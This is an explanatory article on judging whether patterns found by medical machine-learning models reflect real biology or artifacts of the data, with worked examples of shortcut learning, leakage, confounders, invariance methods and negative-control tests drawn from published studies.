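# How to tell whether a model-discovered pattern reflects the world or the training data

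## What it means for a model to discover a pattern

Machine learning builds computer programs from examples instead of rules written by people. In medicine, researchers use it to search images, heart tracings and patient records for links to disease, and have found some that no specialist had noticed. One model tells men from women in photographs of the retina, which eye doctors cannot do by looking. Another picks out people at raised risk of sudden cardiac death from an ordinary heart tracing. Other models got equally good results because of a type of scanner, a hospital's routine or a mistake in the analysis. All of these models score highly on tests, and nobody can tell from the score alone whether a finding reflects the patients or the way the data were collected and analyzed.

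### Training, testing and AUROC

In a hypothetical example, a hospital has chest X-rays of 20,000 patients, and a cancer registry shows that 120 of them developed pancreatic cancer in the following two years. Doctors do not diagnose this cancer from chest X-rays. A research team labels each X-ray "cancer" or "no cancer" and trains a neural network on them. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. This one takes in the pixels of an X-ray and outputs a score between 0 and 1. The scores are meaningless at first. A training program compares them with the labels, calculates how a small change in each parameter would reduce the error, makes those changes, and moves on to the next batch of X-rays. After many thousands of rounds, the resulting function, called the model, mostly gives the cancer patients higher scores than the others.

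Success on the training pictures means little, because a function with so many parameters can fit incidental details of individual pictures, which statisticians call overfitting. The team therefore keeps a random 1,000 of the X-rays, six of them from cancer patients, out of training and scores the finished model on them, which is called a held-out test. As Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) explain in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, a random split gives training and test examples the same distribution. Here, both sets reflect the same hospital, machines and clinical habits.

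The usual measure of success is the AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the share of all possible pairs of one person with the disease and one without in which the person with the disease has the higher score. For example, if two cancer patients score 0.9 and 0.4, and three healthy people score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, there are six pairs. The first patient outscores all three healthy people and the second outscores two, so the model ranks five of the six pairs correctly and its AUROC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0.

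For comparison, a model that separates malignant from benign ovarian tumours reached an AUROC of 0.91 in Van Calster and colleagues' data on 894 women. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Dividing every score by 100 would not change it, but a doctor who read the scores as probabilities would then send almost nobody for cancer surgery. For this and other reasons, there is no AUROC above which a model becomes useful.

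### Why a model can find what experts missed

Experts mostly look for signs that somebody has already named. Training doesn't need a list of signs, because it adjusts the model's parameters to use whatever in the pixels correlates with the label, including faint differences spread over the whole image. The label can also be something that nobody knew when the hospital took the X-ray, such as whether the patient later fell ill. Radiologists seldom learn these outcomes, and even more rarely compare 20,000 images with a registry.

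Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024), in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, compared people with a model in a case from outside medicine. They trained the model to predict from a defendant's mug shot whether a judge would jail the defendant before trial. The photograph alone accounted for between a quarter and nearly half of the predictable variation in the judges' decisions. Demographic traits and the facial features that psychologists had already proposed explained only 22.3% of the variation in the model's predictions. Volunteers who were rewarded for accuracy guessed the decisions from the photographs modestly well. The model did much better, and it remained highly predictive after the researchers controlled for the volunteers' guesses.

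A modern network can have tens of millions of parameters, and they attach to pixels rather than to named features. To find out what the model had picked up, Ludwig and Mullainathan had to generate pairs of artificial faces that differed as little as possible except in the predicted chance of jail, and then ask participants to describe the difference. The participants came up with "well-groomed" and, in a second round, "heavy-faced". Until someone does this kind of work, the discovery is only a score, which shows that something in the picture goes with the outcome but not what it is.

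### Five explanations of a high score

Suppose the pancreatic-cancer model reaches an AUROC of 0.75 in its held-out test, and the team announces that chest X-rays contain a hidden early sign of the disease.

The team may be right that an early tumour makes patients lose muscle long before they feel ill, which would make the chest wall look slightly thinner. If so, the model should keep working in other hospitals, and it should still separate the sick from the healthy among people of the same age X-rayed on the same machine.

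The model may instead depend on age. Pancreatic cancer mainly affects older people, and the bones and large arteries of the chest change with age. A model could therefore use signs of age in the X-ray as a proxy for the disease, without detecting the tumour. This link would probably hold in other hospitals too, but it would add no information beyond the patient's date of birth. Other proxies are less dependable. ecancer's *AI cancer tools risk shortcut learning rather than detecting true biology* describes how a model meant to detect mutations in the BRAF gene might instead use microsatellite instability, a different tumour trait that often occurs alongside them. Its predictions become unreliable in patients who have one without the other.

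Equipment can also create patterns in the data. Suppose the hospital sends people with unexplained stomach pain to one clinic, where an old X-ray machine makes grainy pictures. More of these people turn out to have cancer, so grainy pictures become associated with cancer. This is a dataset artifact, a link that comes from how the data was collected and is absent elsewhere. Toufah, Saad and El Hafidi (2026), in *Label leakage through file headers*, found an extreme example in a public collection of breast X-rays. They gave a simple program only the width, height, total size and proportions of each image file. It separated the breasts that radiologists had rated suspicious from the normal ones with an average AUROC of 0.979, and of 1.00 in the researchers' own copy of the data. A cancer model trained on those files could score close to perfect, and other teams could repeat the result, without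 anyone learning anything about cancer.

Leakage is a fault in the study itself that lets information about the answer get into the inputs, the selection of features or the test set. If dates are wrong, the inputs could include X-rays taken after the diagnosis, which might show a chemotherapy port under the skin. If some patients had several X-rays, images of the same person could also end up in both the training and test sets. Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, cite studies with both kinds of error. One predicted high blood pressure partly from the use of blood-pressure drugs, and another tested its model on patients from the training set. They found errors affecting 329 papers in 17 fields. By May 2024, their running list at Princeton University, also titled *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had reached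 648 papers in 30 fields. However, their definition of leakage includes any test on data unlike the data the claim is about, so it covers many dataset artifacts.

It is hard to measure how much leakage adds to a score. *Evaluating Reliability in Machine Learning Models for Early Chronic Kidney Disease Prediction* (Hossain, Kibria and Shahriar, 2026) reviewed 19 studies, many of which predicted the disease from the blood tests that define it. Studies with high leakage reported an average accuracy of 95.48%, against 80.2% for those without. But adding the defining tests to the same model raised its accuracy from 96.25% to 100%, which suggests that differences between the studies' patients account for part of the 15-point gap.

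The remaining explanation is chance. The invented test set has only six cancer patients. With so few cases, a model with no information would reach 0.75 about once in 64 attempts, so a team that tries forty unrelated models has a nearly even chance of at least one such result. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024) showed in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* how much luck and overfitting can raise a score. They used samples of different sizes to build models that predicted death after injury from four real predictors and ten columns of noise. The AUROC was 0.815 with the full data, but in small samples it ranged from 0.7 to just under 1 when they tested each model on the same patients they had used to build it. Testing on held-out patients removed the upward bias but not the variation in scores. They also warn that a researcher who dislikes the result of one random split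 can split the data again.

### Confounders and shortcuts

A confounder is a variable that makes the input and the outcome appear directly related because it is linked to both. The old X-ray machine is a confounder because it changes the image and the patients scanned on it have cancer more often. Age is another. A shortcut is an easily learned artifact or proxy that a model uses instead of the feature its makers intended.

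Geirhos and colleagues trained a network to tell stars from moons, using pictures in which the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but when the researchers moved the shapes, it did no better than guessing because it had learned position rather than shape. Nothing in the training pictures indicated that shape was the right feature to use. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) lists possible shortcuts of this kind in medical images, including surgeons' ink marks on skin photographs, chest drains and left-right markers on X-rays, and cues that are not obvious to people.

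*Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2019) measured how much a model relied on confounders. The model detected hip fractures on X-rays with an AUROC of 0.78. When test patients with and without fractures were matched on age, sex, body mass index, pain and recent falls, the AUROC fell to 0.67. When they were also matched on factors such as the scanner and the urgency of the order, it fell to 0.52, close to chance. But not every model relies on the confounders in its data. Another team's hip-fracture model kept an AUROC of 0.99 in the same kind of test, though the patients were matched on fewer variables.

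### Why "world or training data" is not a clean split

The five explanations don't divide neatly into patterns that exist in the world and patterns that exist only in the training data. Older people do get more pancreatic cancer, so a model that relies on age has found a fact about the world, but that fact doesn't support the claim about a hidden sign of the tumour. The grain in images from an old X-ray machine also reflects facts about the detector and about which patients a clinic sends to it. Even a chemotherapy port is a true sign of cancer, though it is useless for finding the disease early.

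Some patterns can be called either artifacts or proxies. Badgeley and colleagues cite a study of hospital laboratory tests which found that, for 68% of the tests associated with death, the timing of the order predicted death better than the result did. That pattern can be called an artifact, since it comes from how hospitals work, or a proxy, since doctors presumably order tests at odd hours for patients who worry them. Either way, a hospital can use it to forecast deaths on its own wards, but the timing doesn't help a biologist find a substance in the blood that warns of death.

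Researchers also use the word "spurious" in different ways. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) reviewed 287 papers and found four meanings: a pattern that fails on new data (44% of papers), one irrelevant to the task (36%), one that does harm (28%) and one that a human would not use (18%). Some papers used more than one. Age in the cancer model is spurious in some of these senses but not others. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) argues that every method for measuring or removing bias depends on assumptions about what causes what in the dataset. The claim about a model therefore has to be stated before the pattern can be judged. "This model ranks patients by risk" and "this model has found a sign of early cancer" need different evidence, and age would be a fair basis for ranking patients by risk.

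### Which evidence bears on which explanation

The best-known check is external validation, which tests the model, without retraining, on data collected by other people, in another place or with other equipment. A held-out test is no substitute, because both halves of a random split come from one source. Collins and colleagues call it a misnomer to describe them as independent. Scores often drop on outside data. In *Artificial intelligence models for predicting acute kidney injury*, a review of models for sudden kidney failure, the AUROC often fell by nearly 0.05 to 0.1. But a good external result doesn't prove that a pattern reflects the world. If the second hospital also sends its stomach-pain patients to an old machine, a pattern based on the machine's artifact will hold there too, and one based on age will hold almost anywhere.

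Looking inside a model to find the feature it uses doesn't establish that the model works as the disease does. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) points out that a model can predict the outcomes correctly, and an explanation can describe the model accurately, without anyone having checked that link to the disease. None of the available kinds of evidence rules out all four alternatives to the claimed biology.

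| Kind of evidence | What it can rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Theory: a known mechanism that would produce the pattern | Nothing alone, but it makes the claimed biology more or less likely from the start | All four rivals |
| Control tests on inputs that should not contain the answer | The particular artifacts and leaks they target | Proxies, chance, untested artifacts |
| Re-analysis of the original data and code | Leakage, and luck from trying many versions | Proxies, and artifacts built into the data |
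| Replication through external validation | Chance, leakage confined to the first study, artifacts the new site lacks | Proxies and shared artifacts |
| Follow-up of new patients | Chance, and leakage from after the diagnosis | Proxies, and artifacts of the same clinic |
| Stratified testing, within groups alike in age, scanner and so on | Proxies and artifacts that somebody recorded | Those that nobody recorded |
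| Inspection of the model | A suspected proxy or artifact, if the inspection identifies the feature in use | Whether that feature works in the disease as it does in the model |
| Randomised trials of acting on the score | Chance and leakage as the source of a benefit to patients | Proxies, since a model that works through age can still help |

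## Why accuracy on held-out data does not settle the question

A held-out test with enough cases can rule out overfitting and luck, but it cannot expose a dataset artifact, because a random split puts the artifact into both the training and test sets.

### An example with two hospitals

Suppose hospitals A and B each contribute 1,000 images, and 80% of A's images but only 20% of B's come from people with a certain disease. The hospitals use different scanners, so a network can easily tell their images apart. The images also contain a real sign of the disease, which appears in 70% of people with the disease and 30% of healthy people at every hospital.

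One possible model recognises only the hospital, and gives every image from A a high score and every image from B a low one. In 64% (0.8 × 0.8) of all pairs of one diseased and one healthy person, the diseased person comes from A and the healthy one from B, so the model ranks them correctly. In another 32%, both come from the same hospital and tie, which counts as half. The model gets the other 4% wrong, so its AUROC is 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80. A model that uses only the real sign ranks 49% of pairs correctly and ties on 42%, so its AUROC is 0.49 + 0.21 = 0.70.

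| Where the team tests the model | Hospital only | Real sign only | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out images from A and B | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Within A, or within B | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| A third hospital | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.60 to 0.70 |

If the team holds out a random 400 of the 2,000 images, the hospital model will score about 0.80 on them. A model that guessed would score above 0.60 in fewer than one in a thousand such tests, so the team can rule out chance. Testing on thousands more images from A and B would only make the 0.80 estimate more precise.

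Training on accuracy favours the artifact. Calling everyone at A diseased and everyone at B healthy is correct for 1,600 of the 2,000 people, while relying on the sign is correct for 1,400. Adding the sign to the hospital rule would not raise the 1,600, because most people at A who lack the sign are still diseased (240, against 140 healthy) and most people at B who have it are still healthy (240, against 140 diseased).

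Real networks produce graded scores and would probably use both features, as in the last column. This model scores highest on the held-out test, at 0.86, but within each hospital it does no better than the sign alone. At a third hospital it can do worse than the sign alone, because some new images may resemble A's and others B's.

### Pneumonia X-rays from three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, found a similar situation in a real dataset of 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The labels showed pneumonia in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images but only 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of those from Indiana. Most of the Mount Sinai images were portable scans of inpatients too unstable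 to travel to the radiology department. The labelling program for that hospital also counted pneumonia whenever a radiologist mentioned it as a possibility.

A network trained on X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH reached an AUROC of 0.931 on held-out images from both hospitals. It scored 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images in that test set and 0.733 on the NIH images. It scored 0.815 on images from Indiana, which were not used in training. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave 0.861 on the combined test set. Splitting the test set by hospital was therefore enough to show that much of the 0.931 came from telling the hospitals apart, even without the Indiana results.

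The network had no list of which image came from which hospital, but it could infer the source from the image itself. A second network, trained to identify the hospital, was right for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images and 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai images. One clue was the metal token that technicians place beside the patient to mark left and right. Covering the tokens would not have solved the problem, because most regions of an NIH image were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty. Such marks are called site signatures, and slides of tumour tissue have them too.

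Using a single hospital doesn't remove the problem either. Within Mount Sinai, a network correctly identified whether each of 6,254 test X-rays came from the wards or the emergency department. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% versus 32.8%). Zech and colleagues learned about the scanners only when they later looked through the images by hand.

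To check whether the difference in pneumonia rates was responsible, the researchers built five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each of the two training hospitals. In every set, 5% of patients had pneumonia, and only the split of cases between the hospitals changed. When the rate was 5% at each hospital, the model scored 0.739 on held-out images and 0.732 in Indiana. When it was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the model scored 0.899 on held-out images and 0.641 in Indiana. The held-out score rose by 0.16 even though the model had become no better, and possibly worse, at finding pneumonia in new places.

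The fall in the Indiana score is less certain than the rise in the held-out score. Only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia, and the confidence intervals for 0.732 and 0.641 overlap. In the original data, the model trained on both hospitals also did at least as well in Indiana as those trained on Mount Sinai alone (0.756) or the NIH alone (0.725). A model can use which hospital an image came from and still detect some pneumonia, as the model in the last column of the table above does.

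*Towards Single-Source Domain Generalized Object Detection via Causal Visual Prompts* (2025) describes a more recent experiment of the same design, in which the loss of accuracy was clearer. Models had to find buses and trucks in pictures where colour was linked to the type of vehicle. Strengthening the link from 0.75 to 0.9 raised accuracy for trucks by 4.2% on test pictures with the same link and lowered it by 21% on pictures without it.

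### Models with equal scores that behave differently

In these cases the artifact predicts the labels better than the real sign does, so training should always favour it. The two can also predict equally well. If 70% of A's patients and 30% of B's had the disease, a model using only the hospital and one using only the sign would both score 0.70, and no held-out test on A and B could distinguish them.

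D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many different models with equally good held-out scores. Their simplest example is a standard epidemic model in which each infected person passes on the disease at a rate β per day and stays infectious for D days. Early on, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts can be used to estimate that difference but not β or D separately. For example, β = 0.3 with D = 10 gives a growth rate of 0.2, and so does β = 0.7 with D = 2. Both pairs fit the first weeks equally well, but the first predicts that about 30% of the population will be infected at the peak, and the second predicts less than 5%.

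Neural networks have millions of such numbers. To find out whether the data determines what matters, D'Amour and colleagues trained the same network repeatedly on the same data, changing only the random seed, which sets things like the starting values of the parameters. After confirming that the models had nearly equal held-out scores, they gave each one a stress test, which checks some behaviour that the held-out data doesn't cover.

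They did this with ten models that detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, using a type of camera absent from the training data as the stress test. The models' AUROCs varied more on the new camera than on the ordinary test set, and the difference was too large to attribute to the smaller number of photographs (287 against 3,712; p = 0.007). Two of the models gave almost equally reliable probabilities on each of the four familiar cameras but differed clearly in reliability on the new one, so a clinic could not have used the ordinary test to choose between them.

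Models with nearly the same accuracy on held-out data can differ much more on other data. Fifty networks trained to name objects in everyday photographs averaged 75.9% accuracy on held-out photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated copies of those photographs, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Choosing the model with the best held-out score doesn't help much. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 genetic scores for predicting pressure inside the eye, all about equally accurate for British participants in a large health study. The scores' ranking among those participants was only weakly correlated with their ranking among non-British participants (0.135, where 1 would be perfect agreement).

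Retraining the model with new random seeds is an easy check. If the retrained models make different predictions for patients at other hospitals, the training data did not determine the pattern. Agreement is weaker evidence that the pattern is real, because networks trained on the images from hospitals A and B would all still rely on which hospital an image came from.

### Relations that stay the same across environments

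One response is to look for what stays the same when the circumstances change. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned this idea into a statistical method. It needs data from several environments, such as different hospitals, periods or experiments. Let Y be the outcome, S a set of measured variables, and e and f any two environments. If S contains all the direct causes of Y, then for every value x of those variables:

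P(Y | S = x) in environment e = P(Y | S = x) in environment f

The equation means that once the direct causes are known, the environment makes no further difference to the outcome. The causes may still be common in one environment and rare in another. The equation holds only if the environments do not directly affect the outcome, and the basic method also assumes that no unmeasured variable influences the outcome.

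The method tests every set of variables and keeps those whose relation to the outcome doesn't detectably differ between environments. It identifies as causes only the variables that appear in every set it keeps. Peters and colleagues illustrate one such test with experiments that switched off genes. The activity of the gene YMR321C varied more in these experiments than in undisturbed cells, but the difference was no longer significant for a given activity of a second gene, YPL273W, so YPL273W remained a candidate cause of YMR321C's activity.

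This doesn't work directly for images, because single pixels don't cause a disease. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) therefore proposes learning the stable features during training. Its example is a network that learns to recognise cows by green pasture and camels by sand. If 80% of the cows stand on pasture in one country's pictures and 90% in another's, the link between cows and grass is strong but varies, while the shape of a cow stays the same. Researchers normally shuffle the two countries' pictures together before splitting the data, which removes this information.

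Formally, the network turns each image into features, and a final step, the classifier, turns the features into a prediction. Invariant risk minimisation looks for features for which one and the same classifier is the best possible in every environment. Among these, it picks the ones with the lowest total error. Since that is hard to compute, the practical version minimises this sum over the training environments e:

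Σ [ Rₑ(Φ) + λ · (slope of Rₑ(w·Φ) at w = 1)² ]

Here Φ is the model's output, Rₑ is its error in environment e, and w is a number that multiplies the output. If scaling all the outputs slightly up or down would lower the error in some environment, the slope there isn't zero, which adds a penalty. λ sets the size of the penalty.

Arjovsky and colleagues trained models to separate low digits from high ones in Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in red or green. They made a quarter of the labels wrong on purpose, so a model that used only shape could be right at most 75% of the time. Colour matched the label in 80% of the images in one training environment, 90% in the other and only 10% in the test environment. A model trained in the ordinary way relied on colour and failed in the test environment. A model trained with invariant risk minimisation reached 70.8% accuracy in training and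 66.9% in the test, according to *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2021). Held-out data from the training environments would have ranked this model below one that used only colour, which is right 85% of the time in those environments.

### Where invariance fails

The method would give the wrong answer for hospitals A and B. Of the people with the real sign, 90% are diseased at A (560 of 620) but only 37% at B (140 of 380), because disease is more common at A. The relation from sign to disease is therefore unstable, although the sign is real. The hospital's mark, however, passes the method's test. The best prediction from the mark is an 80% chance of disease for A's mark and 20% for B's, and since no image from B carries A's mark, data from the two hospitals cannot conflict. The method fails here because the hospitals differ in the outcome itself, which Peters and colleagues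 rule out. Giving both hospitals the same share of diseased patients, as Zech and colleagues did in one of their five sets, would make the sign stable and the mark useless for prediction.

Even when the assumptions hold, a few environments may not be enough. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) analyses a simple case with unlimited data, where each image is a linear mixture of stable features and features that vary with the environment. Invariant risk minimisation finds the right model if there are more environments than varying features; otherwise, it finds one that relies on the varying features. Scanners, compression, markers and positioning could easily supply dozens of varying features, while most medical studies have data from only a handful of hospitals. The paper also proves that a nonlinear model can look almost ideal in every training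 environment and still be wrong nearly every time where the artifact's link to the outcome is reversed.

More environments don't help if they all share the artifact. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves for a linear model that if the artifact is related to the outcome in the same way everywhere, no amount of data is enough to identify the stable features. If the relation does vary, the number of examples needed grows with the inverse square of the variation, so environments that differ half as much require four times as many examples. Data from a few very different hospitals can therefore be more informative than data from many similar ones.

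Zhou and colleagues' experiments fit the theory. On Colored MNIST, they measured each model's accuracy on the group of images where it did worst. When the link between colour and label was the same in all training environments, this accuracy was 54% for ordinary training and 61% for invariant risk minimisation. When the link differed strongly between environments, the figures were 76% and 84%. Varying the link improved ordinary training by 22 points, while using invariant risk minimisation instead added 7 or 8. Results on photographs of birds and faces showed the same pattern, but there they weakened the artifact instead of varying it, which makes the task easier for any method.

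### What benchmarks found

Results on a wider range of images have mostly been disappointing. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared nine training methods on seven collections of images, training 45,900 networks and testing each on an environment left out of its training. Ordinary training reached an average accuracy of 67.0%, and invariant risk minimisation reached 66.0%. No method beat ordinary training by more than one percentage point.

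Every method has settings, such as the size of the penalty, that a researcher must choose. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose them for Colored MNIST by accuracy on held-out data from the training environments, invariant risk minimisation scored 51.8% and ordinary training 52.0%. When they chose them by accuracy in the test environment, the scores were 70.2% and 58.5%. Invariant risk minimisation could avoid using colour, but choosing settings by held-out accuracy led to ones that used it. A team with a new medical finding has the same problem, because it has no data yet from the hospitals where the pattern might fail.

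Later work has not removed the difficulty. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) attributes most previously reported gains to inconsistent testing. It adds that performance still drops sharply in WILDS, a benchmark of ten real-world datasets that includes tissue slides, even for methods that do well on artificial tasks. In *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026), most existing methods generalised poorly on three benchmarks with built-in artifacts, and some did worse than ordinary training. A new method did much better, with a gain of 38.9% over ordinary training on the bird photographs, but it uses some unlabelled images from the setting where the model will be used.

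Training on more varied data can also make models less accurate on ordinary pictures. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) reports this drop in two models that handle both images and text after they were trained on more kinds of artifacts, although they became more accurate on unfamiliar artifacts.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that each of these methods assumes a particular kind of stability, and that the assumption can't be tested in advance. Some artifacts are also stable almost everywhere. Zech and colleagues mention collapsed lungs, which doctors treat by putting a tube into the chest. Many X-rays labelled "collapsed lung" show the tube, so a network can learn to detect the tube instead of the collapse. It might do well at many hospitals, because they all use tubes, but miss collapsed lungs in new emergency patients who don't have a tube yet.

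## Control tests with answers the data should not contain

A negative control can sometimes expose an artifact that testing at more hospitals cannot, because all of them share it. One example is the tube that doctors insert for a collapsed lung. Researchers repeat their analysis in a form that should fail if the claimed pattern is real. If it succeeds, the data contain some other clue to the answer. Laboratories do the same when they run a virus test on pure water, where a positive result reveals contamination.

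*Rethinking Machine Learning Model Evaluation in Pathology* (Javed, Juyal and colleagues, 2022) recommends two control tests for models that find cancer in microscope slides. A model that sees only the empty background around the tissue should do badly, and so should one that sees only tissue without cancer. A control is informative only if the suspected artifact could produce a high score and the claimed biology could not. Predicting a coin toss for each patient would not be informative, because the scanner and clinic don't affect the coin either.

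The table applies five controls to the hypothetical model that predicts pancreatic cancer from chest X-rays, supposedly by detecting an early effect of the tumour.

| Control | What the team does | What an unexpected result exposes | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implausible target | Trains the same network to predict the weekday of the X-ray | Marks of a clinic, machine or period | Artifacts linked to cancer but not to the weekday |
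| Outcome the mechanism should not predict | Checks whether the cancer score also predicts cataracts | Proxies such as age | Proxies and artifacts specific to cancer |
| Relevant region removed | Trains on the margins of the picture, outside the body | Lettering, markers, a scanner's grain | Anything that appears only inside the body's outline |
| Shuffled labels | Deals the cancer labels out at random and repeats the whole analysis | Luck, and some kinds of leakage | Proxies and artifacts |
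| Planted artifact | Adds a small mark to most of the cancer images used in training | How readily the network uses a shortcut, and whether the team's checks notice | Whether the real images contain one |

The test in the last row is a positive control because the team knows that the artifact is there. The test in the second row works best for specific claims. For example, a heart tracing that reveals a tendency to dangerous rhythms should predict deaths from those rhythms much better than it predicts other deaths.

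Shuffling the labels takes little work but catches only some problems. If the team keeps the model's scores fixed and shuffles only the test labels, it learns how often luck alone would produce the AUROC of 0.75 (about once in 64 shuffles). To catch leakage as well, the team has to shuffle the labels before selecting any features and retrain the model each time. An average AUROC clearly above 0.5 then suggests an error in the procedure. But shuffling also breaks the link between the old X-ray machine and cancer, so even a model that relied entirely on the machine would pass this control.

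### Beans, beer and knee X-rays

Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) used implausible targets to show how easily a false discovery can arise. They used knee images from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a US study of knee disease, with over 25,000 images according to Medical Economics' *AI thinks it can tell whether you drink beer*. They trained ResNet18, a small standard image-recognition network, to identify patients who avoided refried beans or beer. The AUROC was 0.63 for beans and 0.73 for beer. Nobody expects a knee to show either habit, but if the target had been a disease, people might have mistaken an AUROC of 0.73 for a discovery.

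The researchers linked these scores to several confounders in the images. *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*, an announcement from Dartmouth Health, the hospital system where two of them work, lists differences in X-ray equipment and markers of the clinical site. The algorithm could also learn to predict the year of the X-ray. A model can use such clues to predict diet if diets differ between clinics. As with hospitals A and B, a model that recognised only the clinic would score 0.63 if 63% of patients avoided beans at one clinic and 37% did at another of the same size. For beer, the shares would have to be 73% and 27%. That gap is very wide, so the network may well have combined several clues.

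The researchers had only marginal success in removing the confounders. When they prevented the network from learning one, Hill said, it learned another that it had previously ignored. *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis* (Koback, Hill and colleagues, 2024), the team's conference paper from earlier that year, had stressed careful preparation of X-ray images. The larger study found that preparation alone could not remove or correct the features behind the shortcuts.

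Hill and colleagues conclude that research claiming to find new medical attributes in images with such networks has to meet a higher standard. One way to apply this standard is to use implausible targets as a baseline. A team that found a new sign of disease in the same knee X-rays with an AUROC of 0.65 would have little to report, because the beer prediction scored higher. A score of 0.85 would be more interesting but still wouldn't prove the claim, since the clinic or the equipment may be more closely linked to the disease than to beer drinking.

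A knee may contain some information about beer drinking. Dartmouth Health describes the predictions as having no medical basis, but diet affects weight, and *Emergence of Deep Learning in Knee Osteoarthritis Diagnosis* lists obesity among the known risk factors for the disease. Men also drink more beer than women on average and have larger knees. Part of the 0.73 could therefore come from proxies in the patients' bodies. Such proxies would not show that knees record beer drinking, but a team that used beer as a negative control might wrongly blame its scanners for the result. Comparing drinkers and abstainers of the same sex and weight at the same clinic would help separate the two explanations. Even the year of the X-ray is an imperfect target, because the study X-rayed many people repeatedly and they were older each time.

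### Removing the region that should matter

Lee, Puyol-Antón and colleagues (2025), in *An investigation into the causes of race bias*, cropped and blurred heart scans to find out where a model's information came from. They used magnetic resonance images of 218 Black and 218 White volunteers from UK Biobank, a large British health study. The groups were matched for age and sex, and everyone was scanned on the same model of scanner. A network distinguished the two groups with 96% accuracy. Cropping the images tightly around the heart reduced accuracy to 55%, close to guessing. When the researchers blurred the heart and left the rest, accuracy was still 91%. These results would refute most of a claim that the network had detected a racial difference in the heart itself.

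The same study shows why a low score after cropping is hard to interpret. A network that received only the experts' hand-drawn outlines of the heart chambers reached 74%, compared with 55% for cropped images of the actual hearts. The outlines kept the heart's position in the frame, which cropping removed, and this may explain the difference. The network may also have failed to learn something that was present in the cropped images. Blurring has the opposite weakness, because a blurred patch can still reveal the size and position of what it covers.

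Lee and colleagues also made heat maps of the areas that most influenced the network. In 42% of the test images, the strongest influence came from tissue outside the heart, such as the fat under the skin, and in another 50% it came from image artifacts. But some of these artifacts come from the body, since skin and fat can appear as repeated echoes across a magnetic resonance image. Even a perfect map would therefore not cleanly separate the effects of anatomy from those of equipment.

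*Mask of truth* (2024) found strong evidence of shortcuts by masking parts of chest X-rays, much as cropping retinal photographs later raised doubts about a reported sign of autism. Masking revealed no sign of shortcuts in a model for glaucoma, a disease of the optic nerve. The paper doesn't treat this as proof that there were none, because a model can use the right part of the eye but the wrong feature within it.

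### Race from chest X-rays

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, found that networks can predict a patient's self-reported race, which they treat as a social rather than biological category, from an X-ray. Radiologists generally consider this impossible. The chest X-rays came from about 209,000 patients in three collections: MIMIC-CXR from Boston, CheXpert from Stanford and a private collection from Emory University in Atlanta. Networks trained on one collection and tested on the other two recognised Asian, Black and White patients with AUROCs between 0.91 and 0.98. A network for chest CT scans had an AUROC of 0.96 on held-out patients, 0.87 at Emory and 0.90 at Stanford.

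The obvious proxies explained little of this. Body mass index alone gave an AUROC of 0.55, the diagnoses at most 0.61, and a combination of age, sex, disease and build 0.65. The network also did well on X-rays without any abnormal finding. It scored only 0.75 after training on data with an equal distribution of diseases. That result is harder to interpret because balancing a dataset usually means discarding images, so the smaller training set may account for part of the drop.

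Gichoya and colleagues then degraded the images. One filter removed broad shapes and left only fine texture, and networks still recognised race when the radiologists on the team could no longer tell that the image was an X-ray. Reducing the images to 160 by 160 pixels left the AUROC above 0.95, and even at 4 by 4 pixels the networks beat chance. Noise lowered the AUROC to between 0.74 and 0.80, and blurring lowered it to between 0.64 and 0.72. In most cases, the networks could identify race from one ninth of the image nearly as well as from the whole image.

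These tests can rule out a letter in the corner or a single bone as the only source of the pattern. They can't show whether the pattern comes from the patient or the scanner, because the body's tissues and the scanner's processing both affect large parts of the image. Zech and colleagues, for example, could identify the hospital from most regions of an X-ray.

The external results don't settle the question either. Gichoya and colleagues took them as a sign that the networks do not rely on local differences in how hospitals take X-rays, but the networks could still rely on practices that hospitals share. If staff everywhere used a portable machine for 60% of Black patients and 40% of other patients, a model that recognised only portable X-rays would score 0.60 at every hospital, so each external validation would reproduce the result.

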